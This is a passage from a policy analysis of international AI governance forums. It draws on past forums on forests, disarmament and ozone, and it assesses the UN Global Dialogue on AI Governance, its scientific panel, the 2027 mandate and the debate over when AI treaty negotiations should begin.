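Governments can also keep a subject under discussion for decades by replacing one forum with another. At the 1992 Rio summit, many industrialised countries wanted a convention on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as a threat to their control over their own resources, and the summit adopted only a non-binding statement of principles.

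In 1995 governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests for two years. They followed it with the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests in 1997 and the UN Forum on Forests in 2000. Members of the first two bodies agreed on about 270 proposals for action but could not agree on whether to have a treaty.

The 2000 mandate required governments to consider within five years what a mandate for a legal framework should contain, but they did not agree on such a mandate. In 2007 they adopted a non-binding instrument and left the question of a convention to a 2015 review, where they extended the existing arrangement to 2030.

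An end date can therefore force a decision without bringing a treaty closer, because governments can decide to create another forum. The working group on marine life also had a deadline, and its work led to a treaty. One likely reason is that by 2011 both the European Union and the developing countries wanted a marine treaty, though for different purposes. Supporters of a forest convention never found a package that would win over Brazil and the United States.

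In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued that governments created the UN Forum on Forests because they felt obliged to cooperate on the environment, but gave it no capacity to make policy. If he is right, the forum did not lose influence, because governments never meant it to have any.

### Delay, vague mandates and absent ministers

A government that benefits from the absence of rules gains from every additional year of talks, because it can keep developing the technology in the meantime. When governments extended UN talks on autonomous weapons by two years in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of obstruction.

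Long talks do not prove bad faith, however, as the nine years of meetings on marine life show. A better test is whether a reluctant government states what would satisfy it and keeps to that. Pakistan has said it would consider a treaty on fissile material that also covers past production, and it has submitted a working paper on this, so other governments have a specific demand they could meet or refuse. But delay gives Pakistan time to produce more material, so the demand may be both a real condition and a way to stall.

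If a mandate is vague, members first have to work out what to discuss. The UN Disarmament Commission's working group on emerging technologies was meant to foster "common understandings" about a field that includes AI, missiles and quantum computing. By its second year, it had heard briefings on other UN processes and held a brainstorming exercise, according to a chair's summary (UN Disarmament Commission, 2025). Delegations had stressed, among other things, that innovation should advance human dignity, but negotiators could not derive a treaty obligation from that principle. The AI summits have a similar problem, because each host can change the theme.

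The Commission's working group on outer space had a narrower task, to help put into practice a list of measures that experts had drawn up in 2013, and it completed this task. But the reports on fissile material failed despite a precise mandate, and the marine working group made progress even though its mandate was loose and its members took five years to define their own question.

Forums also make less progress when ministers and senior officials stop paying attention, because junior delegates without new instructions can only repeat the old position. Some governments have quietly moved staff from the Conference on Disarmament to forums that achieve more. But senior attention alone has not revived the Conference. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General addressed it in person and a record 50 states asked to attend as observers, according to UNODA, but members still did not start substantive work.

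By contrast, the seismologists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban did much of their work when no treaty was in sight and ministers had little reason to follow it. A forum probably needs senior officials much more for making political choices than for designing and testing equipment.

### Moving the issue elsewhere

When a forum is deadlocked, governments can move the issue to a body with different members or rules, a practice scholars call forum shifting. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons all came from negotiations outside the Conference on Disarmament. This advanced those issues but weakened the Conference, which was left with the subjects on which governments could not bypass the objectors.

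Opponents can resist attempts to move a stalled forum's work elsewhere. In 2005 Canada, Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden drafted a General Assembly resolution to set up committees on the four main subjects of the Conference on Disarmament. The committees would have handed their results to the Conference if it agreed on a work programme. Powerful states complained to the Canadian government, which dropped the plan, and the other sponsors then did the same.

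A government can also object to each forum in turn. In December 2025, the General Assembly decided by 167 votes to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted against them. In April 2026, it said that the Disarmament Commission was the wrong place to discuss emerging technologies. Together, the two positions suggest that the United States did not want the UN to discuss the subject at all, though it may have had particular objections to each forum.

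Governments kept their earlier work on cyber security when they moved it to a new forum. In 2026 a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced a working group open to all states. Global Partners Digital (2026) reports that the new body's structure came from the working group's final report, and that it will meet for two weeks a year and hold a review conference every five years. It decides by consensus. The UN now has a permanent forum for cyber security, but discussions there could go on for as long as those on forests have.

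### When AI changes faster than the agenda

Even a forum whose members work well together can finish too late, because AI capabilities advance quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. Anthropic, an AI developer, estimates in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

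The growth over any period follows from the number of doublings:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold between annual sessions and 64-fold over a two-year mandate. If the best systems could complete four-hour tasks when governments wrote the mandate, they could complete 256-hour tasks, or more than six working weeks, by the time the forum reported.

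METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 was closer to seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 295-fold | about 5,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 35-fold |

The last column corresponds to a full cycle of the Disarmament Commission. The higher figures assume that the trend continues, which is uncertain. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

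After a 64-fold increase in task length, delegates who rely on the evidence they had at the start would be discussing systems far less capable than the ones in use. The increase does not make AI 64 times as dangerous, because risk depends largely on the nature of the task, the system's safeguards and who can use it.

Other subjects change more slowly. The Commission's recommendations on outer space relied on a ten-year-old expert report, and advice such as notifying other states before a rocket launch was still useful. Some questions about AI should stay relevant as long, such as who receives notices of training runs and what happens if a government refuses an inspection. Members of a forum could discuss these at annual sessions and leave numbers that change quickly, such as computing thresholds, to a technical group that meets every few months.

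### Keeping a stalled forum alive

Some diplomats think a stalled forum is still worth keeping. In *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*, Ebo (2026), a senior UN disarmament official, called the Commission's failure to complete its cycle a "tangible loss". He argued that the understanding and common language delegates develop there can make progress possible later in other bodies.

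Pakistan's Tahir Hussain Andrabi defended the Conference on Disarmament in similar terms while presiding over it in August 2026. According to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he compared it to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, and said the bus was not at fault. He added that governments would struggle to rebuild such a body and its expertise. Pakistan has itself done more than most governments to keep the fissile material treaty off the programme. Still, the Conference negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention under essentially the same rules.

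The seismologists are the best evidence that a stalled forum can preserve useful work, since negotiators used the network they had spent 18 years designing and testing. But a forum whose delegates only exchange positions has less to preserve.

The expert groups on fissile material give less clear support to the argument that stalled forums leave behind knowledge and contacts for later negotiations. Their reports will remain available if talks ever begin, but turnover weakened the personal contacts from the start. Australia, Hungary and South Korea each replaced their expert during the first group's four sessions, and Mexico sent three experts in turn. Individual experts can still use their experience elsewhere. India's expert, Amandeep Singh Gill, later chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons and became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology.

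A stalled forum does harm if governments insist that its subject be discussed only there. On fissile material, the General Assembly has repeatedly sent the question back to the Conference on Disarmament, which cannot take it up. A government that opposes a treaty banning its production for weapons can therefore support both the expert reports and the venue without risking negotiations. Diplomats could maintain the same contacts and expertise in a forum without an exclusive claim to the subject.

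## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a preparatory body

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not the only body that discusses its subject. It has met only once, so it is too early to call it stalled. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, before the first session, governments fixed the Dialogue's subjects, length, output and resources, which determine much of what it can achieve. They also set one task for 2027 that could matter for a future treaty.

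### What the resolution allows

The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, so delegates could not, for example, prepare the question of whether a duty to give notice of training runs should cover military ones. Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to separate, because an army and a hospital can use the same model.

For civilian AI, the UN General Assembly listed seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
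- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical and other implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing AI
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The stated aim is to close digital divides and help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Delegates can discuss limits on developers under the first topic, but they do not have to.

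The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. UN staff support them "within existing resources and mandates", and donors may contribute if they do so publicly. CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI, was much smaller but had a budget for meetings and one and a half staff posts of its own.

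The scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue works under two restrictions. The first is that its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Such reports can still be relevant to negotiations, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change follows almost the same formula, and governments responded to its findings when they opened climate negotiations in 2007. The second and more important restriction is that the AI panel's task is to assess existing research. Its members can report how well published methods detect hidden training runs, but they have no mandate to test a method themselves, whereas the seismologists in Geneva tested their own monitoring network.

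### What governments cut from the drafts

Paragraph 8 of the resolution, which sets the task for 2027, changed with each revision in the summer of 2025.

| Version | Who would do the work | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June | Not specified | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | Two facilitators appointed for this purpose | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before the review |
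| Fourth revision, 17 July | The facilitators of the review itself | A negotiated declaration, which companies and other groups could endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue | Common understandings on priority areas |

The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June would have been the most useful version for a future treaty. It would have required governments to consult on a resolution and set a deadline for adopting it. Because the Assembly opens negotiations by resolution, supporters of a treaty could have tried to include a negotiating mandate in this one.

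The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July had a different advantage, because the officials who negotiated the declaration would also have run the review that received it. The final version has neither advantage. The Co-Chairs of the Dialogue will pass their result to whoever runs the review, and the Assembly does not have to decide anything about it.

Governments also loosened the clause on the Dialogue's future. The second revision of the draft UN General Assembly resolution required a review of the Dialogue and the panel during the Assembly's 2027–2028 session. Under the final text, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether they continue. The resolution sets no end date for the Dialogue's annual sessions, so it is unclear whether the Dialogue would lapse if the Assembly made no decision.

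Other changes strengthened the panel and protected its scientists' independence, even as governments asked less of themselves. The final text requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision only encouraged. It also allows the panel to update the Assembly twice a year instead of once, and limits how many members may share a nationality or an employer.

### The consultations and the Geneva session

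The first Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to a UN press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

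The governments' ranking is understandable because most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, while many lack the computing power to use AI well. Their ranking makes the Dialogue less likely to prepare limits on training runs soon. But governments can trade different priorities, as they did in the talks on marine life. A similar package on AI could combine safety tests for frontier models with access to computing power.

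The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries took part, so about 30 of the UN's 193 members were absent. A Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, says that all 193 took part, but this is probably the number invited. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all.

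Two days gave the 163 delegations little time to speak. If they had spent six hours each day on nothing but government statements, each delegation would have had about four and a half minutes. A delegate addressing all eight questions about notifying training runs would have had 33 seconds for each.

The actual programme left even less time. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours for the first governmental plenary, or 44 seconds per delegation if all had spoken. It also lists two thematic sessions at the same hour, so a delegate who came alone had to choose between them. In a letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026), the Co-Chairs reported 366 expressions of interest in helping to lead the four thematic discussions.

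Tammsaar conceded to reporters that the Co-Chairs could not do everything in their allotted two days, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They had condensed the seven topics into four themes: opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights.

### What the summary records

The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

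The UN Innovation Network lists the four areas in which the Co-Chairs saw convergence. The first is that AI could help development if its risks are also considered. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills should be addressed through investment and cooperation. The third is that governments and developers must consider human rights throughout a system's life and protect children in particular. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a good place for countries to meet. A government could endorse all four and still oppose any rule on frontier developers.

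The Co-Chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences cover most of what negotiators would have to settle, including what any rules would apply to, which rules should come first and who would run them.

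Governments may agree less than they appear to, even on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements from Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Japan and Turkey. An omission is weak evidence of opposition, since Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. But the summary does not show which governments would accept human rights language in a negotiated text.

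The same scholars found one recurring theme on which they think governments could make real commitments: access to AI technology for all countries and the ability to set conditions on that access. This matches the governments' own ranking.

### The panel's report and how it reaches governments

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the AI summits' scientific report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. They presented a preliminary report at a one-hour plenary in Geneva on the first morning.

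According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in length every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel warned that governments may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought including them would politicise the evidence.

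Under the resolution, the panel presents a report at every Dialogue, but governments do not have to respond. López told reporters in Geneva that the report and the summary would be the basis for the common understandings of 2027. But paragraph 8 only requires the next Co-Chairs to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders", without naming the panel. The Co-Chairs are free to use the report, but a government that dislikes a finding could object that the mandate does not require them to. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban, by contrast, were explicitly instructed to take the seismologists' work into account.

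The evidence will also become dated between sessions. At the growth rates the panel gives, the length of tasks that AI agents can handle would grow 2.7- to 5.7-fold in the ten months from Geneva to New York. The panel can partly correct for this with its next annual report and the shorter, single-subject briefs it has begun to publish.

The panel's dependence on existing research is harder to correct. A few companies do most frontier training, and the panel has no power to demand their records. If the companies do not publish the size of their training runs or how often a safety test fails, the panel has little to assess.

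### How the major powers have treated both bodies

The United States allowed the General Assembly to create the Dialogue and the panel without a vote, though it was willing to object to resolutions at that meeting. It cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

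The United States took a different position when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, whose terms began in February 2026. It requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Newsday reports that the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

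Accounts of the American role in Geneva differ. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States", though they also describe the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, writes that American and Chinese representatives were both present but reluctant to make collective commitments. Tanner and colleagues identify the American speaker as Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. So the United States did attend, but a working-level official is unlikely to have had instructions to explore an agreement.

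China supports the UN bodies but is also building an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country has joined. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, in which 24 signatories cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At a private Brookings discussion in July, several participants feared the two projects would split AI governance into two camps.

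The European Union has been more supportive of the panel. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative in Geneva said AI governance needs credible science from independent experts and urged governments not to compete by lowering their standards.

### The task for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members, while South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

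The Co-Chairs do not seem to have issued a roadmap yet. On 12 November the Center on International Cooperation wrote that the Co-Chairs were still shaping one, and the UN's website for the Dialogue lists the dates but no plan of work.

Unlike their predecessors, they must also hold the consultations required by paragraph 8 on common understandings about "priority areas". The result goes to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether to renew the Dialogue and the panel.

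The first Co-Chairs had 248 days between their appointment and the Geneva session, and their successors have 199 before the New York session. The two-day limit applies only to the Dialogue itself, so the Co-Chairs could hold many rounds of consultations before May, and the resolution does not bar them from continuing until the review. Any serious preparation of questions for a treaty would have to happen in those consultations.

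The term "priority areas" is the weak point in this mandate. Governments could easily agree that safety is a priority, but that would not help negotiators much. The Co-Chairs could also word a priority as a question and list the answers that governments prefer. For serious AI incidents, for example, they could ask which incidents a government must report to others, and whether it must do so within one day or ten. The result would still be a common understanding, because governments would have agreed on where their positions differ.

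UN Secretary-General António Guterres has offered another candidate. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* explains that the organisers did not intend the summit to negotiate rules. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, and to share lessons from serious incidents. These subjects are narrow enough for a few months of consultations.

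Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to decide how hard to press the proposal.

### Scoring the Dialogue

The ratings below are judgments of how useful the Dialogue is as preparation for a treaty on frontier AI, though most governments created it for other purposes.

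| Test | Rating in late 2026 | What would improve it by September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Weak | One or two narrow questions, with the main options and the governments behind each |
| Handover | Fair | A recommendation that the General Assembly has to accept or reject |
| Decision rule | Fair | A clear procedure for recording disagreement when governments cannot reach a common understanding |
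| Membership | Fair | Senior American and Chinese officials in the consultations |
| Risk of stalling | High | Renewal with a narrower task and a date for the next decision |

The Dialogue has started on agreed facts, but on none of the other four products that negotiators need. The panel has supplied facts, and governments have listened to its report without accepting each finding. The first session did not aim to produce working definitions, options or a way to check compliance.

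The Dialogue's arrangements for handing over its work look better. The General Assembly will receive the common understandings and has the power to open negotiations, and the review has a date. Many older forums had neither a recipient with that power nor a review date. The process lacks a recommendation to negotiate, and nobody has asked the Co-Chairs to write one. Staff continuity is also poor because the Co-Chairs change with every session.

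The decision rule has so far caused no trouble because governments do not have to approve the summary and so cannot block it. In 2027 they do have to agree, and the resolution does not specify how. If the Co-Chairs seek consensus, as UN officials usually do, one determined government could block agreement. The vote to appoint the panel's scientists shows that the Assembly is prepared to outvote the United States on AI, but such a vote could not bring the United States into a treaty.

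Membership gets only a fair rating despite the 163 delegations. According to the panel's figures, two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the country with the larger share sent an adviser.

The Dialogue is more likely to stall from neglect than from deadlock. More than 500 of the submissions included requests for the process to continue after July, and the UN called this an area of consensus in its press release. Governments and campaigners may therefore find it easiest in 2027 to agree to keep meeting, as governments have done on forests.

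### Proposals to reform it

The most detailed proposal came before the first session. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from the Center on International Cooperation, wanted the first two Dialogues to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". This would be a single framework with six annexes:

- a common framework for evaluating frontier models
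- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a plan for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for the use of AI by public authorities
- a mechanism to make national rules more compatible
- a paper on options for coordinating the institutions that deal with AI

The first annex would do the most to prepare a treaty. It would contain shared categories of risk, thresholds at which developers must disclose information, and a common way to test models, which the scientific panel and national regulators would develop together. The third annex would give developing countries something they want, so the roadmap could become a package like the one on marine life.

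The proposal would take the Dialogue beyond its mandate. Camelli and de Mooij call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", yet they want a framework that governments can negotiate, including a negotiated declaration. The panel would also have to go beyond existing research to develop a testing framework, and its members might have to recommend particular tests. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN provided no new money in its regular budget for any of this. Governments could solve these problems by changing the mandate, but their first chance to do so is in September 2027.

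Since the Geneva session, the Center on International Cooperation has focused on using the present mandate well. In September it argued that the months between sessions would determine whether broad participation leads to a common political understanding, and it singled out child protection as a theme on which cooperation could advance. In November it suggested that the new Co-Chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the second Dialogue. This would require little and would partly make up for the panel's absence from paragraph 8.

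Child protection would be a good trial for the method. Both Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue named it as a priority, and Tammsaar thought governments could put aside their political differences on this issue. But success there would be weak evidence that the method could work for frontier AI, because rules to protect children would mostly concern how companies offer their products and would not stop any government from building a more capable model.

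Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, want the Dialogue to move towards obligations. They would separate issues that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already documented. For the documented harms, the Dialogue would set out expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines". They also want permanent regional meetings with their own resources and a formal way for civil society to submit evidence.

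The Dialogue has no authority to enforce a red line or make disclosure mandatory, but it can sort the issues. This would save time, since delegates with four minutes each should not spend them repeating what is already known. Regional meetings would also give delegates more time to speak. If the 163 delegations met in five groups of about 33, each delegation would have 22 minutes over two days instead of four and a half.

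According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups drew up their own red lines for the Co-Chairs' summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these bans appears among the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence, and military uses of lethal force are also outside the Dialogue's mandate. The last ban listed is the closest to the concerns about frontier AI, and the United States and China might share an interest in it.

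### The case for exchange only

Some observers think the Dialogue should not prepare negotiations. One speaker at the Brookings discussion said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, without creating new frameworks.

There are good reasons for this view. By November 2025 there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, according to Camelli and de Mooij, while 118 countries took part in none of the international ones. A government new to the subject may gain more from comparing other countries' rules than from arguing over a text. The first Co-Chairs also set up an online "AI Partnership Hub", where governments and organisations can list projects for others to join without needing a common position.

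Komaitis argues that governments do not agree on what AI governance is meant to achieve. They disagreed for decades about how to regulate the internet, he says, but they shared the aim that networks should connect. If he is right, consultations on common understandings will produce wording that each government interprets differently, as happened with autonomous weapons.

Governments that want rules can act without waiting for the Dialogue. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that groups of states had often moved ahead on climate and human rights before all 193 members agreed.

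The argument that a modest mandate keeps the United States involved is weaker. The American delegation voted against the appointment of the panel's members even though the panel cannot prescribe anything. The United States sent one adviser to the Dialogue in July, although nothing was asked of it there. A narrower mandate might keep the United States from leaving altogether, but there is little sign that it would lead the country to send anyone more senior.

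Two days a year is also little time for 163 delegations to exchange views, and governments have already committed to more than an exchange of views in paragraph 8. The Co-Chairs could reserve the May session for exchange and use the consultations to prepare one question, such as the reporting of serious incidents. If governments failed to agree on it, the Co-Chairs could still send the September review a list of the options and who supports each.

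## Whether AI treaty talks should wait for deliberation

By September 2027 the UN Global Dialogue could give governments one or two prepared questions at most. Some people think AI treaty talks should wait for such preparation, and others think the danger is growing too fast for a delay. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. Speakers there and elsewhere that year took four main positions: deliberate first, negotiate now, let the leading AI states agree first, or have no binding treaty. Each position depends on a disputed premise that can be partly tested against past negotiations.

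### Deliberate first

The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. Negotiators need shared facts and a limited set of options.
2. Governments do not yet have these for frontier AI.
3. Talks that open without them will fail or fix bad rules in a treaty.

Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 largely accepted that governments are unprepared. The UN Foundation's summary of the meeting, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), lists the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. Participants expected the Global Dialogue to build a shared understanding before it delivered answers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in September, when a reporter asked him why world leaders should not use their annual meeting the following week as a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one properly,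 according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

The American government also thinks governments know too little. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But he wanted UN bodies to help countries build their own expertise. A lack of knowledge is therefore a reason to postpone a treaty only for those who would want one once they knew more.

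The claim that unprepared talks fail is harder to assess. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a useful test because governments tried twice to agree on limits. Between 1982 and 1985 they negotiated a general convention but could not agree on controls for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main such chemicals. The United States and its allies wanted to ban most uses in spray cans, which several of them had already done at home. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity at a level its companies had not yet reached. In 1986 the UN's environment programme held workshops in Italy and Virginia, where officials and scientists compared the effects of different controls without negotiating. Formal talks opened that December and produced the treaty nine months later.

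The workshops probably helped, but other things had changed too. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported some international limits. Governments adopted the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, since they would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews. If the parties couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could tighten the limits for everyone. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the chemicals. A premature rule does much less damage if the parties can change it without negotiating a new treaty.

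Preparation also takes time, so it brings a treaty forward only if it saves more time than it uses. Suppose governments start again after each failed attempt, and every attempt has the same chance of success. Then, on average:

months to a treaty = months of preparation + (months per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds)

The table applies this to some invented figures.

| Approach | Preparation | Each attempt | Chance of success | Average time to a treaty |
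|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate at once | None | 24 months | 1 in 3 | 72 months |
| Prepare, and talks become shorter and more likely to succeed | 18 months | 18 months | 2 in 3 | 45 months |
| Prepare, and talks only become shorter | 18 months | 18 months | 1 in 3 | 72 months |
| Prepare, with no effect on the talks | 18 months | 24 months | 1 in 3 | 90 months |

On these figures, the time saved by shorter talks only offsets the time spent preparing. Preparation leads to an earlier treaty if it also makes the talks more likely to succeed. It can do that when talks would otherwise fail through ignorance or confusion, but eighteen months of workshops will not help much when governments want opposite things. On ozone, governments learned more at about the same time as their interests converged, so it is hard to say how much the preparation contributed.

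### Negotiate now

Those who want talks immediately reason as follows:

1. Thorough preparation takes years.
2. The danger from frontier AI grows faster than that.
3. A deadline makes governments reveal their positions and agree on a text.

The best-known statement of this position is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

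The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its organisers leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", so they too expected governments to deliberate, but to finish in about fifteen months. Their example red lines would need very different amounts of preparation. The United States and China have already endorsed one of them in principle, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another would ban manipulating large populations with systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" of persuasion, and governments would have to agree on how to measure persuasion before they could apply it.

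Governments will almost certainly miss the date, since they had not opened negotiations on such an agreement with five weeks of 2026 left. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres instead asked them in Bridgetown to develop his proposed risk framework within a year. He thereby moved the date back by almost a year and asked for less, since such a framework need not prohibit anything. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that governments will also miss his 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons.

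The danger may still be outpacing the institutions, despite the missed date. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, claims that it is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) worried that the first Global Dialogue would not meet until 2026, which they called "an eternity in AI timelines".

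A deadline can lead governments to adopt a treaty before they have settled its main dispute, as the talks on a pandemic agreement show. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate an agreement, and they set May 2024 as the deadline. They missed it, allowed themselves up to another year, and adopted a text in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks that January. The text covers prevention, research and the supply of medicines, but it leaves the details of the central exchange to an annex. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and drugs in return for providing samples of dangerous viruses. Governments decided that the agreement could not open for signature until they had adopted the annex as well.

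The deadline produced a text, but it came a year late and left open the issue on which governments disagreed most. The text was still somewhat useful because it narrowed a very broad negotiation to one well-defined dispute. An AI agreement written to a deadline might also contain broad prohibitions and leave the tests and thresholds for later. It would give technical experts a clear assignment, but it would not restrain developers until the experts had finished and governments had accepted the result.

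### Let the leading AI states agree first

A third group would start small, on these premises:

1. A few countries host most of the development of frontier AI.
2. Those countries can agree faster among themselves than 193 governments can.
3. Other countries will join later.

Guterres also argued for this in the September press conference, saying that the countries with the "highest capacity" in frontier AI should establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. The dialogue between the United States and China comes closest to such a group.

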